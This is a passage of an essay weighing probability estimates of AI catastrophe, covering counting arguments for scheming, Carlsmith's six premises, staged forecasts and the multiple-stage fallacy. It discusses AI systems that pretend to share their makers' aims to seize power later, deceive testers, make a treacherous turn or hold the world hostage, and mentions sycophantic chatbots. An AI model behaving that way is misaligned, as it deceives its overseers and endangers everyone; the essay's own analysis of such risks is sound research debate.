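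Some defenders of the argument accept this. In a reply to *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026), a LessWrong post that criticises such arguments, one commenter put the chance that a random superintelligent network would be friendly at 1 in 10⁹⁹⁹⁹, but raised it to about 20% for a network trained on human data and perhaps 50% after further training. These numbers were off-the-cuff, but they show that the final estimate can depend very little on the count.

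### Whether training draws goals at random

Carlsmith made a narrower counting argument in a later report, *Scheming AIs*. A schemer is a system that pretends to share its makers' aims to gain power later. In his strict version, a schemer can earn high reward with almost any goal, while a non-schemer needs a fairly specific one, so other things being equal we should expect training to produce a schemer. His "hazy" version, which he finds more convincing, is that training seems able to produce a schemer in many ways, so the possibility deserves substantial weight.

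Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply with a parody about a neural network that learns to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and the number of functions that fit the 992 examples perfectly has more than 430 million digits. Almost all of those functions give wrong answers to most other sums. The same reasoning therefore implies that the network should memorise its examples and fail on everything else, but in practice networks learn to add.

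Belrose and Pope also cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks that were nearly perfect on the training examples but no better than chance on new ones. Many of these networks were close to the ones ordinary training finds, so ordinary training avoids bad solutions even when they are nearby. Belrose and Pope attribute the counting argument's error to the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when there is no reason to favour one. They conclude that the chance of scheming arising spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting the counting argument can't establish a figure that low, since it only removes a reason for worry. To support the figure, they also rely on brief arguments that the structure and learning tendencies of neural networks make scheming unlikely.

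The AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that the parody should count the ways of building each function, and that simple functions have many more of these than complicated ones. Suppose every program is 20 bits long. A rule that takes 5 bits to write leaves 15 bits free, so 2¹⁵ = 32,768 programs carry it out, while a rule that needs all 20 bits has only one. Counting this way leads us to expect that networks will find simple patterns that also work on new examples, as they do. Hubinger doubted that anyone understands real neural networks well enough to do this count properly, so he was defending the method more than any particular probability.

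Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, argued in the comments on Belrose and Pope's post that learning harmful goals differs from learning to add incorrectly, because a network that has learned the wrong rule for addition will get sums wrong, while a capable schemer will give the right answers during training whatever its goals are. He granted that counting arguments provide negligible evidence for doom if systems that understand their situation and scheme are unlikely for other reasons.

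Another commenter cited an experiment by Langosco and colleagues with a video game in which the coin was always at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to go right instead of collecting the coin. Moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training levels fixed the problem, even though countless other strange rules would still have fitted the data. This is good evidence that training can distinguish an intended goal from a rival when the two lead to different behaviour in training, but weak evidence about a schemer, whose behaviour differs only once it has a chance to take control. Researchers can't safely test what a network would do with the power to overthrow governments in the way that they can test it on new sums.

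*Counting arguments in AI safety* raises a different difficulty, which is that "a random goal" has no definite meaning until somebody specifies how to choose the goal. Its example is a random chord, a straight line between two points on a circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle depends on how the chord is chosen. Choosing the two end points at random gives 1/3. Choosing a random point on a radius and drawing the chord through it at right angles to the radius gives 1/2, and choosing the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle gives 1/4.

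The commenter who gave the astronomical odds replied that almost any reasonable way of choosing would leave friendly goals very rare. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, but evolution produces legs easily. Nobody knows how hard it is to design a training process that produces harmlessness as reliably. Unlike Belrose and Pope, the author accepted that counting arguments provide some evidence, but held that they provide less the further they are from how training actually works.

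### Where the burden of proof lies

*The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* recommends starting out pessimistic about any new, complex software that people's safety depends on, because such software usually goes wrong in ways its makers didn't expect. It quotes Yudkowsky's complaint that people can't claim a 50% chance of winning the lottery just because they will either win or not. The record of software failures is evidence, but mostly of failures that people survive and then fix. It supports a forecast of catastrophe only when combined with the claim that there is no second try, which *Superintelligence 12* includes in its summary of Bostrom.

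*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* argues that the arguments in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* are compatible with any probability of takeover between 10% and 90%, since AI systems might learn to scheme or might learn to follow instructions. One commenter compared this to guessing the last digit of 139!, the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to 139. That digit must be 0 because 10 is one of the numbers multiplied, though someone who hadn't noticed this might think all ten digits equally likely. The comparison shows that feeling unsure doesn't make even odds reasonable, but it doesn't establish the disputed point, that the case for AI catastrophe is as conclusive as the arithmetic.

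The burden of proof can also depend on the stakes. A regulator may keep a new drug off the market until its maker shows that it is safe, even if most such drugs are harmless. Someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely could still demand the same of AI companies. But if any system might be behaving well only until it has a chance to do harm, good behaviour in tests can never fully prove that it is safe. Demanding complete proof would then amount to a ban unless researchers found some other kind of evidence.

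### What "alignment by default" includes

Optimists also use the word "default", in the phrase "alignment by default". The blogger Bentham's Bulldog gives alignment by default a 70% chance and says it fails if building a superintelligence with roughly today's methods would kill or disempower everyone. The main method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a system's answers and training makes the highly rated kind more common. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* uses the phrase similarly, and calls it plausible that "the ordinary alignment training methods of today" will produce systems that keep following instructions even with far more power than they had in training.

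"Default" here includes a good deal of deliberate safety work. Bensinger also claims that systems won't share our values if nobody tries to align them, and someone who believes in alignment by default can agree. But they must disagree with Cotra, whose hypothetical company trains its model on human feedback and works hard on everyday safety. Bensinger's claim about what happens "absent alignment breakthroughs" allows for even more safety work, since years of steady research might improve today's methods without a breakthrough. Someone who expects today's methods to fail but steady research to succeed could accept Cotra's conditional claim and reject this one.

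The boundary of "alignment by default" is unclear even to people who use the term. Bentham's Bulldog concedes that a plan by the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris might count as alignment by default or as something more. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* also describes developers repeatedly using partly trustworthy systems to build slightly more capable and more trustworthy ones. The first system might come from ordinary training, but the rest is a planned research programme. One commenter objected that trusting the first system at all assumes somebody has already solved alignment.

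Moving the boundary between ordinary methods and special research can change the probability of alignment by default without changing anyone's forecast of catastrophe. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that ordinary methods fail, and that special research would prevent catastrophe in 80% of those cases, which leaves a 10% risk. Companies then adopt some of that research as routine, as the forecaster expected. Ordinary methods now fail only 20% of the time, and the remaining special research prevents catastrophe in half of those cases. The chance of alignment by default has risen from 50% to 80%, but the risk of catastrophe is still 10%.

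## The case that catastrophe needs a chain of failures

Many people who think AI catastrophe is unlikely accept that any one of the steps leading to it could happen, but they argue that all of them would have to. A reasonable person can doubt each step, and the doubts compound. If each step has a 70% chance, the chance that all of them happen is 24% with four steps and 12% with six.

In a discussion of Carlsmith's report, one forecaster defended breaking a forecast into steps. The forecaster argued that people tend to overestimate the chance of war when two countries clash, and that estimating the probability of each intermediate step usually brings the overall estimate down.

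Multiplying the probabilities of the steps gives too low an estimate if catastrophe can happen without one of them, so the estimate is only as reliable as the claim that every step is necessary. Three examples differ in how well that claim holds up.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's premises concern AI systems that make and carry out plans, understand reasonably well what they would gain from power over people, and outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as research, engineering or persuasion. Each probability below assumes that the earlier premises are true, and all of them cover the period up to 2070.

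| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to release | 40% | 21% |
| 4. Some released systems seek power and do more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 14% |
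| 5. This grows into the permanent disempowerment of nearly everyone | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith doubts premise 2 because collections of specialised tools might do the work without any system that plans and understands its situation. On premise 3, he thinks penalising visible power-seeking during training might help a lot, and he expects ordinary testing to expose many dangerous systems unless they actively deceive the testers.

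His doubts about premises 4 and 5 are more about how people would respond. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina. Companies would have strong reasons to avoid a loss of that size, but it is still far less severe than the disempowerment of humanity. He expects smaller failures to come first and lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. Such restraint has precedents. Nuclear accidents led the United States to use less nuclear power, and people have avoided cloning humans mainly for ethical reasons.

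He also describes how such corrections could fail. AI might improve too quickly for anyone to learn from the early accidents. Safe systems might cost more or do less than risky ones, which would put careful companies at a disadvantage. And a treacherous turn might come long after release.

When Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10% in May 2022, he didn't change the report's figures for the individual premises. Fairly small changes to them would double the total. For example, raising premise 2 to 95%, premises 3 and 5 to 48% and premise 4 to 77% gives just over 10%. When he tried optimistic and pessimistic figures himself, the totals ranged from about 0.1% to about 40%, and he said that even his central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending on his mood.

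Critics of the report objected that catastrophe could happen even if some of the premises were false. Carlsmith replied that most of the premises hold in nearly every scenario where power-seeking AI causes a catastrophe. The first premise is only that the systems are feasible, and any scenario in which AI permanently takes power from humanity involves enormous damage and mass disempowerment. Premises 2 and 3 are therefore the main ones that could be false even if catastrophe happens.

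He admits that the argument misses some scenarios besides the one in which somebody builds a dangerous system out of curiosity. A company might release one by accident, even though nobody found it attractive to release, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might still seek power. Premise 2 could also be false without making anyone safer, if companies come to prefer a design that falls just outside Carlsmith's definition but is just as dangerous.

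The size of this gap matters more than its existence. Carlsmith would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises, which would make them between a sixth and a third of the enlarged total. In his reply to critics he was less definite, and said only that he didn't see them as more than about half of the risk. If they were half, his original 5% should have been about 10%. He also invited critics to describe scenarios of this kind that could plausibly account for more than two-thirds of the risk, and said he hadn't yet heard a strong candidate.

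This is a fairly good defence of the premises. Even if the premises miss half the risk, correcting for that would leave Carlsmith's estimate far below Soares's.

### A ten-step forecast of transformative AI

The lowest of the three figures comes from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023), in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*. They wrote it for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, whose judges put that probability between about 10% and 45%. Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI.

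They forecast "transformative AGI" rather than catastrophe. They define it as AI that can do nearly all valuable human work for $25 an hour or less and is already in use on a large scale. But their argument has the same form as Carlsmith's, and it bears on his first premise, since AI can't cause a catastrophe until somebody can build the systems responsible.

| Step | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
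| Researchers invent the necessary algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AI systems can learn jobs faster than people do | 40% | not needed |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Cheap, capable robots are available in large numbers | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enough | 46% | 99% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 90% |
| Delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% | 95% |
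| Wars don't derail it | 70% | 90% |
| Pandemics don't derail it | 90% | 95% |
| Severe depressions don't derail it | 95% | 98% |
| **All of them** | **0.4%** | **41%** |

Whether the learning step is an obstacle depends on the deadline. People learn most skills by practising in sequence, with each attempt building on the last, and an AI chef can't bake a hundred soufflés one after another any faster than a human can. If an AI system needed 20 or 30 years to learn a skilled job, algorithms invented in the 2030s would arrive too late. Developers would need a shortcut, such as realistic simulations or many copies of a system pooling what they learn. With a deadline of 2100, they would have time to train systems without a shortcut, so the chain would no longer include this step.

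The 16% for running costs relies on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a human brain performs between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ operations per second, and that this much computation would have cost roughly a million dollars an hour on 2023 hardware. To reach $25 an hour, the cost would have to fall by a factor of about a hundred thousand. They expect better hardware to provide a factor of ten to a hundred, so the rest would have to come from AI that needs far less computation than a brain.

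For chips and electricity, they treat seven levels of demand as equally likely. The lowest would require fewer than 100,000 silicon wafers (the discs from which manufacturers cut chips) and less than one large power station, which they think the world would almost certainly manage. The highest would require more than a billion wafers and 10,000 power stations, which they consider almost impossible. The average chance of success across the seven levels is 46%.

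They also try to condition each figure on the earlier steps. For example, they put the chance of a severe war by the deadline at 40%, higher than they otherwise would, because a country whose rival was close to transformative AGI might attack to stop it. They think such a war would delay transformative AGI past the deadline three times out of four, which gives a 30% chance of derailment by war.

They acknowledge the criticism, made of such estimates in general, that multiplying ten probabilities is almost certain to produce a low number. They respond that nearly the same list gives 41% in the column for 2100. So the list itself doesn't force a tiny answer, though the figures for 2043 could still be too low.

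#### Whether catastrophe requires these steps

Some of the steps follow from the definition. If robots can't do physical work cheaply, AI hasn't taken over nearly all human work. But Allyn-Feuer and Sanders let readers who think robots are unnecessary set that step's probability to 100%.

Catastrophe requires less than transformative AGI does. They distinguish between AI that endangers civilisation by doing ordinary work on a vast scale and AI that does one exceptional thing, such as designing a virus that kills everyone. In the second case, they say, cost is irrelevant because the system only has to succeed once. It also might not need large numbers of robots or thousands of new power stations.

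Leaving out the steps for running costs, robots and mass production of chips gives about 9%, more than twenty times the paper's headline figure of 0.4%. This calculation is rough because the paper estimates the later steps on the assumption that the earlier ones have happened. The result is also the probability that dangerous systems exist, not that they do any harm. Even so, it undercuts the paper's conclusion, stated with "a fair degree of certainty", that the problems of alignment and existential risk won't become pressing within twenty years. The 0.4% figure supports that conclusion only for catastrophes that require cheap AI throughout the economy.

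#### How the steps look in late 2026

The step on chips and electricity now looks too pessimistic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the data-centre revenue of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, at about $16 billion a year in early 2023, and thought its growth of about 50% a year was too fast to count on. *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (Fortune, 2026) reported $89 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter. Annualised, that is about 22 times the rate three and a half years earlier. Chip output has probably grown by less, because revenue also rises with prices.

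AI has also made progress on the software steps. OpenAI claimed in *Research acceleration* (2026), based on its own assessment, that its system does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, though people still direct the work. This suggests that AI can learn some expert work without decades of sequential practice, but it provides little evidence about physical jobs or work whose goals are hard to specify.

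These developments raise the total less than one might expect. Setting algorithms, fast learning, and chips and electricity all to 100% raises it from 0.4% to 3.6%, and setting robots to 100% as well raises it to 6%. The total stays low mainly because of the 16% estimate for running costs. Raising that to 80% as well would bring the total to 30%.

So whether the estimate is right depends heavily on whether the brain is a good guide to how much computation AI needs. Existing systems do some skilled work for a tiny fraction of a million dollars an hour, which suggests that the brain is a poor guide for those tasks. But the step covers nearly all human work, and doing some of it cheaply doesn't show that the rest will be as cheap.

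Fast progress would also make several steps more likely at once. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders assume that if transformative AGI comes by 2043, it will probably come near the end of the period, which leaves many years in which a war or a pandemic could derail it. They advise anyone who expects it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of these risks substantially.

### Five steps in a review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

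The blogger Bentham's Bulldog reviewed Yudkowsky and Soares's book and gave his own estimate in five steps. He started with the things that could prevent a catastrophe and judged each on the assumption that the others had failed:

1. Nobody builds superintelligent AI that pursues goals (10%).
2. Alignment by default works (70%).
3. Researchers solve alignment with more sophisticated methods (70%).
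4. AI systems try something terrible before they are strong enough to succeed, and people shut them down (60%).
5. The systems can't kill or disempower everyone even if they try (20%).

Catastrophe happens only if all five fail, so he multiplied the chances of failure:

$$0.9 \times 0.3 \times 0.3 \times 0.4 \times 0.8 \approx 0.026$$

He is optimistic about the second step partly because he finds existing systems friendly, and their written reasoning hasn't shown them seriously considering a takeover. He rejects the comparison with evolution, which shaped humans to have children but left them with desires they can satisfy while using contraception. He argues that developers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead, training a system in many situations and penalising any move towards harming people. If ordinary training isn't enough, he expects researchers to benefit from running the same system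 repeatedly in the same situation, and from the help of AI.

He also used the arithmetic against Yudkowsky and Soares's near-certainty. Someone who sees a 90% chance of things going wrong at each of the five steps should put the chance of catastrophe at 59%, and at 80% per step it falls to about a third. To be 95% sure of catastrophe, a person would have to be about 99% sure at every step.

This is a good reason to ask where such confidence comes from, but the comparison is slightly unfair to the book. Its title is a claim about what happens if somebody builds superintelligence, so the first step isn't part of it. The remaining four steps at 90% each give 66%. Yudkowsky and Soares could also accept the arithmetic and say that they are about 99% sure of each remaining step.

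Catastrophe requires all five failures only if each success would be enough to prevent it. The first and last clearly would be, at least while they remained true. The third is less clear, because researchers could solve alignment without every developer using the solution. If there is a 20% chance that an important developer doesn't apply a known solution, the chance that this step prevents catastrophe falls from 70% to 56%, and the total probability of catastrophe rises from 2.6% to 3.8%. Shutting down a dangerous system works permanently only if nobody builds another one. Bentham's Bulldog may have meant his percentages to cover these problems, but a reader who takes the descriptions literally will get too low a total.

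He acknowledges that someone with a low estimate also has a reason to raise it. Suppose a person who puts the risk at 1% decides there is a 90% chance that this figure is right, a 2% chance that the right figure is 30%, and an 8% chance that it is zero. The average is then 1.5%, even though the person thinks zero is four times as likely to be right as 30%. Doubts about the steps lower the product, but doubts about the whole estimate can raise it, because a 1% estimate can be too low by far more than it can be too high. He mentions well-informed people whose estimates range from 10% to about a third, and says he wouldn't call a figure near 30% crazy.

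He doesn't treat 2.6% as reassuring either. He compares humanity to passengers in a car driven by a ten-year-old who has never driven, and he wants the world to do much more to reduce the risk.

The 2.6% covers only misaligned AI. Bentham's Bulldog separately estimates about an 8% chance that people will use AI to cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. If the two figures don't overlap, they add up to a little over 10%, and his five steps account for only about a quarter of that risk.

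## The charge of the multiple-stage fallacy

In August 2015 the election forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump about a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Trump was leading the polls, but Silver thought he still had to get through six "stages of doom". *A lesson in the errors of statistical thinking* (Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam, 2016) paraphrases these as keeping the public's attention, withstanding scrutiny, doing well in the first states to vote, building an organisation, accumulating delegates and reaching a majority at the party convention. Silver gave Trump a 50% chance at each stage, which makes the chance of passing all six 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

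Trump won the nomination. Yudkowsky used the forecast to illustrate what he called the multiple-stage fallacy: making an event look improbable by splitting it into many stages and giving each too low a conditional probability. Soares then brought the charge against Carlsmith's report in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, and Max Harms, an alignment researcher at MIRI, brought it against the five-step estimate by Bentham's Bulldog. Harms follows Yudkowsky in dividing the fallacy into three mistakes: people don't update enough when they assume that earlier stages have happened, they treat stages as necessary when the event could happen without them, and they give every stage a middling probability.

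### What went wrong in the Trump forecast

Silver published his own account of the error in May 2016. According to Business Insider's *NATE SILVER*, he admitted to "a big mistake" and thought most of the problem may have been that his early figures were educated guesses made without a statistical model. He wrote that past nominations did suggest Trump was an underdog, but that there were too few of them to justify such a low number. In a passage quoted in *We didn't just get unlucky* (2016), he called 2% or 5% too low but said that 10% or 15% would have been entirely appropriate. So he thought his estimate had been too low by a factor of about five, but not that he should have made Trump the favourite.

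An error of that size doesn't require a large mistake at any one stage. Raising each of the six probabilities from 50% to 70% gives an overall probability of 12%.

Silver also warned that a single event is weak evidence of whether a forecast was good, since things with a 2% chance sometimes happen. Trump's victory is moderate evidence against the 2% figure, because it was six times as likely if the right figure was 12%. But critics chose this forecast after they knew the result, so we can't infer from it how often forecasts of this kind fail.

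Silver's later revisions are more informative. Kiwiblog's *How 538 got Trump wrong* (2016) quotes his estimates: 5% in September, 6% in November, around 7% in early December and 12–13% in early January. Nobody had voted by then, so Trump had passed at most the first two stages. Four remaining stages at 50% each would give about 6%, while 12.5% requires an average of about 59% each. Five months of Trump staying ahead therefore raised Silver's implied estimate for each remaining stage only from 50% to about 59%. In *Did data journalism lose*, the Princeton election analyst Sam Wang (2016) thought Trump's nomination was nearly inevitable by early February.

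Wang blamed motivated reasoning, the tendency to reject evidence for conclusions one dislikes. That would explain the slow revisions even if the six-stage format played no part. Silver's own explanation, the lack of a model, doesn't single out the format either. The format may still have made a low number look better supported than it was. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016) discusses Silver's later claim that his starting estimate should have been 10–12%. Comparing that figure with the 1.6% from the stages would have given anyone reason to recheck the stages.

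Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam suggest another check, which is to add up the candidates' chances. Seventeen candidates were running, and they faced similar obstacles. If each had a 2% chance, the total would be 34%, although one of them was almost certain to win. A forecaster can raise the total by giving the other candidates better odds at each stage, but that would have been hard to justify when Trump was ahead of them in the polls.

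### Learning too little from each stage

The chain rule is a theorem, so splitting an event into stages can't produce a wrong answer by itself. If the total is too low, either some of the conditional probabilities are too low or the event can happen without one of the stages. Rejecting an estimate merely because it multiplies several numbers is also a mistake, jokingly called the "multiple stage fallacy fallacy".

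But the conditional probabilities are hard to estimate, because one has to work out what one would believe about the fourth stage if the first three had already happened. Soares thinks that if the first two stages on a list happen and both are surprising, some underlying force is probably pushing all the stages the same way. He believes Silver missed this.

A worked example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose catastrophe requires five safeguards to fail, and there is a 30% chance that the world is "hard", so that each safeguard fails with a probability of 90%. Otherwise each fails with a probability of only 20%. Before anything has happened, the chance that any particular safeguard fails is

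$$0.3 \times 0.9 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.41$$

Multiplying five of these gives 0.41⁵, or about 1.2%. The correct calculation treats the two kinds of world separately:

$$0.3 \times 0.9^5 + 0.7 \times 0.2^5 \approx 0.177$$

The true probability is about 18%, fifteen times the first answer. An estimator who goes through the safeguards in order also gets 18% if they treat each failure as evidence that the world is hard.

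| Safeguard | Chance that the world is hard, given the failures so far | Chance that this safeguard fails too | Chance that all have failed up to here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 41% | 41% |
| 2 | 66% | 66% | 27% |
| 3 | 90% | 83% | 22% |
| 4 | 98% | 88% | 20% |
| 5 | 99% | 90% | 18% |

By the fourth safeguard, almost no doubt remains about which kind of world it is. Someone who knows about the problem but moves only halfway from 41% to the correct figure at each stage will use 41%, 54%, 62%, 65% and 65%. These multiply to 5.7%, less than a third of the right answer. So someone can sincerely try to condition on the earlier stages and still get an estimate that is much too low.

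The same structure fits Silver's forecast quite well. In *How Trump conquered the Republican Party* (2026), Silver calls the forecast the biggest mistake of his career and explains that 2012 had seemed to show that populist candidates could surge in the polls but wouldn't survive sustained scrutiny. If that lesson was wrong for 2016, it was wrong for every stage at once. Suppose there was a 20% chance that it was wrong, and that Trump had a 90% chance of passing each stage if it was wrong and a 40% chance if it was right. Taken separately, each stage then has the 50% chance that Silver gave it, but the chance of passing all six is 11%, which is within the range he later called appropriate. These inputs are invented, and others would give a different total, but they show that Silver could have been right about each stage separately and still wrong about the six together.

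Carlsmith's remedy, which is to make the shared cause a separate premise, would apply here too. In his replies to Soares, he suggested estimating the probability that Trump is a really effective campaigner, then adding the chance that he wins without being one. The remedy works only when the forecaster can name the cause.

#### When the shared cause is the forecaster's own view

Even when the steps in an argument don't affect each other, a single belief can influence a person's estimates for several of them. Someone who thinks technology usually advances smoothly may doubt that alignment will be hard, because they expect there to be time to fix each problem, and may also doubt that a system could seize power before anyone reacted. If technology actually advances in jumps, both probability estimates are too low. Among the reviewers of Carlsmith's report, those who thought alignment would be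 hard also tended to think the final takeover was more likely, but there were too few reviewers for this to be strong evidence.

People usually make multiple-stage estimates because somebody else has a higher estimate, so each step that happens is evidence for the other person's way of thinking. Soares similarly argues that if the first couple of stages somebody named in advance happen, the thinking that led them to name the whole series probably had some merit.

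Suppose each of four steps has a 30% chance on a sceptic's view of AI and a 90% chance on a pessimist's, and the sceptic thinks there is a 20% chance that the pessimist's view is right. Once three steps have happened, the sceptic should raise that 20% to 87% and give the fourth step a chance of about 82%. This adjustment is hard to make in imagination because the sceptic has no new understanding of AI to work from, only a reason to trust someone whose arguments still seem unconvincing.

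This kind of error probably matters more to Carlsmith's estimate than any routes to catastrophe that his premises leave out. Soares and Carlsmith judged the same three premises, but Soares gave 77% and Carlsmith gave about 5%, so omitted routes can't explain that gap. Adding them would only double Carlsmith's total, even at his upper figure for them, whereas ignoring the shared cause in the five-safeguard example made the answer fifteen times too low.

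#### Bentham's Bulldog and the defence that he conditioned

Bentham's Bulldog knew about the fallacy when he wrote his estimate, and he denied committing it because he had conditioned each step on the earlier failures. He also thought his steps differed from Silver's, because a candidate who gets through the first three stages will very likely get through them all, whereas it is far from certain that everyone dies even if developers build misaligned agents and nobody gets an early warning.

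Harms replied that people can commit the fallacy even when they tell themselves they are conditioning. The halfway calculation above supports him, but it doesn't show that Bentham's Bulldog made this mistake. Bentham's Bulldog gave alignment by default a 70% chance, and gave more sophisticated methods a 70% chance if the default fails. The published figures don't show whether he lowered the second estimate to account for that failure. He would have adjusted a good deal if he had started from 90%, for example, and not at all if he would have given those methods 70% anyway.

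Harms does identify a belief that could link the steps. He thinks he and Bentham's Bulldog disagree mainly about whether models like Claude are already aligned. Bentham's Bulldog thinks they are, and sees the danger in future systems. Harms thinks no existing system is aligned, and that current models look friendly mostly because they are too weak to do serious harm. He pointed to sycophantic and antisocial behaviour by several chatbots, and in conversation Bentham's Bulldog conceded that the models' lack of agency explained more than their niceness did.

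If Harms is right, several steps get worse together, because ordinary training is less likely to work, researchers have less reason to trust the AI systems they hope will help them, and good behaviour in tests is weaker evidence that a system is safe. Suppose learning that ordinary training had failed would lower the chance that better methods succeed and the chance of a successful shutdown to 40% each. The total would then rise from 2.6% to 7.8%.

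Dependence between steps can also lower the risk, if an early failure frightens people into preventing later ones. Soares doubted that it would. He described the coronavirus as a ten-trillion-dollar warning about pandemics and bet that the world still wouldn't stop gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous to study them. Carlsmith found the example fairly compelling, but he thought a rogue AI that killed 50 million people before anyone stopped it would produce bans and intense international cooperation. Soares agreed that a disaster like that might change things, but he didn't expect one, because the system would have to be capable enough to kill millions but not everyone. If Carlsmith is right about the reaction and such disasters do come first, later failures are less likely than they would be without a warning.

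### Treating optional stages as necessary

Multiplying all six probabilities in the Trump forecast assumed that failure at any stage would end the campaign. Bar-Yam and Bar-Yam saw little justification for this assumption, since a candidate might, for instance, do badly in the early states and recover.

Harms argues that Bentham's Bulldog's five steps also leave out routes to disaster. People might deliberately use an obedient superintelligence to do something terrible, which Bentham's Bulldog counts separately at 8%. Humanity might lose power gradually, by being outcompeted or by giving up more and more of what makes us human to keep up. If attack turns out to be much easier than defence, a single misaligned superintelligence might hold the world hostage with a weapon that could kill everything alive, even if nearly all the others are aligned.

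The last route shows how much an omission can matter when an estimate is low. Bentham's Bulldog gives a 90% chance that somebody builds superintelligent agents and a 70% chance that ordinary training then aligns them, which makes a 63% chance that both happen. If a single rogue system still caused a catastrophe in 10% of those cases, that would add 6.3 percentage points to his estimate, more than twice his original total.

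Whether he left this route out depends on what the 70% means. Harms restated the step, with Bentham's Bulldog's agreement, as saying that the large majority of systems end up aligned "such that there's no existential threat from them". A world with one successful rogue might not fit that description, and the 30% chance of failure would then already include it. But someone who arrives at 70% by thinking about how a typical system behaves may not have considered how likely a rare exception is, or how much damage it could do.

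Harms adds that the story in which people stay in charge also depends on assumptions that could be false, and that nobody should be sure they have found them all. This is a reason to put some probability on routes to catastrophe that aren't on any list, but it doesn't establish how much. An estimator could reasonably add half a percentage point or ten points.

### Giving middling numbers to everything

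The third mistake is keeping estimates near 50%, which makes any event look unlikely if the list of stages is long enough. Bentham's Bulldog's total of 2.6% is close to the 3.1% that five even chances would give. But his individual probabilities of failure range from 30% to 90%, so he didn't just assign 50% to each stage.

Harms bases this part of the charge on a remark in the review that many steps in the argument for doom are quite uncertain when one takes "the outside view" on each. The outside view means judging a case by how similar cases usually turn out, or by how often people are wrong about such things, rather than by its details. Harms objects that a forecaster who has already imagined a detailed sequence of conditional worlds can't sensibly go back to general uncertainty when assigning a probability.

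His example produces an answer that is too pessimistic. To survive superintelligence for a century, humanity has to survive it in 2026, then in 2027, and so on. Someone who knows nothing special about 2093 might put the chance of surviving that year at 99%, which sounds confident. Using the same figure for all hundred years gives a 63% chance that superintelligence kills everyone at some point. But if people have lived alongside superintelligence until 2093, they have probably found a way to make it safe, so the risk that year should be much lower than at the start. If the annual risk begins at 1% and halves every decade, the total for the century is about 18%.

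The example also shows that giving every stage a probability of 99%, without updating as the evidence accumulates, can distort the result as badly as using 50% if there are enough stages.

Carlsmith argues that his shorter argument has too few stages for this to be a serious problem. He told Soares that the arrival of AI, the difficulty of alignment and the failure to cope with it are separate claims, that the argument needs all three, and that reasonable people can doubt each for different reasons. The accusation that he had stretched the argument to lower the number therefore rang false to him. This answers the charge of padding well, but it helps less against the first mistake, because even three stages can share a cause. If the earlier example had three safeguards instead of five, the true probability would be 22%, but multiplying the separate figures would give 7%.

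### Whether staged estimates are usually too low

Critics sometimes claim that the method has a record of giving low answers, but good evidence for this is hard to find. The argument that it must give low answers has two weaknesses. Suppose a skilled forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the first stage, and that this chance falls to 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next five because later stages are harder to judge. The chance of not underestimating any of them is then only 8%. But this figure comes from multiplying six rough probabilities, so anyone who distrusts the method has to distrust the argument too. An underestimate at one stage also doesn't make the total too low if an overestimate at another cancels it out.

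Yudkowsky's second example of the fallacy was an estimate for cryonics, the practice of freezing people after death in the hope that future technology can revive them. The blogger jefftk had made the estimate by listing the things that would have to go right, and he answered the accusation point by point in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016).

He had made each probability conditional. For example, he estimated the chance that the cryonics company would go out of business given that society hadn't collapsed first. He thought it unlikely that running a simulation of his brain would be too expensive, because a world able to do it would probably have very cheap computers. He had considered physical revival as an alternative to simulation, but put it below 0.1% because the chemicals that protect the body during freezing are so toxic. As for middling numbers, he admitted that his first version had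 included so many categories for "other" problems that they added up to a 75% chance of failure, an error he had since corrected. He had also wanted cryonics to work, and had decided before doing the sums how high the probability would have to be for him to sign up.

He accepted that it is very hard to imagine earlier stages as vividly as if they had happened, and thought this was a reason to take such predictions much less seriously. But he pointed out that two bad examples can't show that a method is bad. Businesses routinely multiply the rates for each step to estimate how many customers will complete a purchase, and he thought this works much better than guessing the overall rate.

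That example is weaker support than it looks. If 1,000 people visit a shop's website, 200 put something in the basket, 100 of those go to the checkout and 60 pay, then the rates are 20%, 50% and 60%, and their product is the correct 6%. The 60% is already conditional on the earlier steps, because it is measured only among people who reached the checkout. A forecaster of AI catastrophe has to imagine that the earlier steps have happened and estimate the next probability from there. The method clearly works when somebody can measure the conditional rates, but its success in shops doesn't show how well it works when somebody has to estimate them.

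### What a critic has to show

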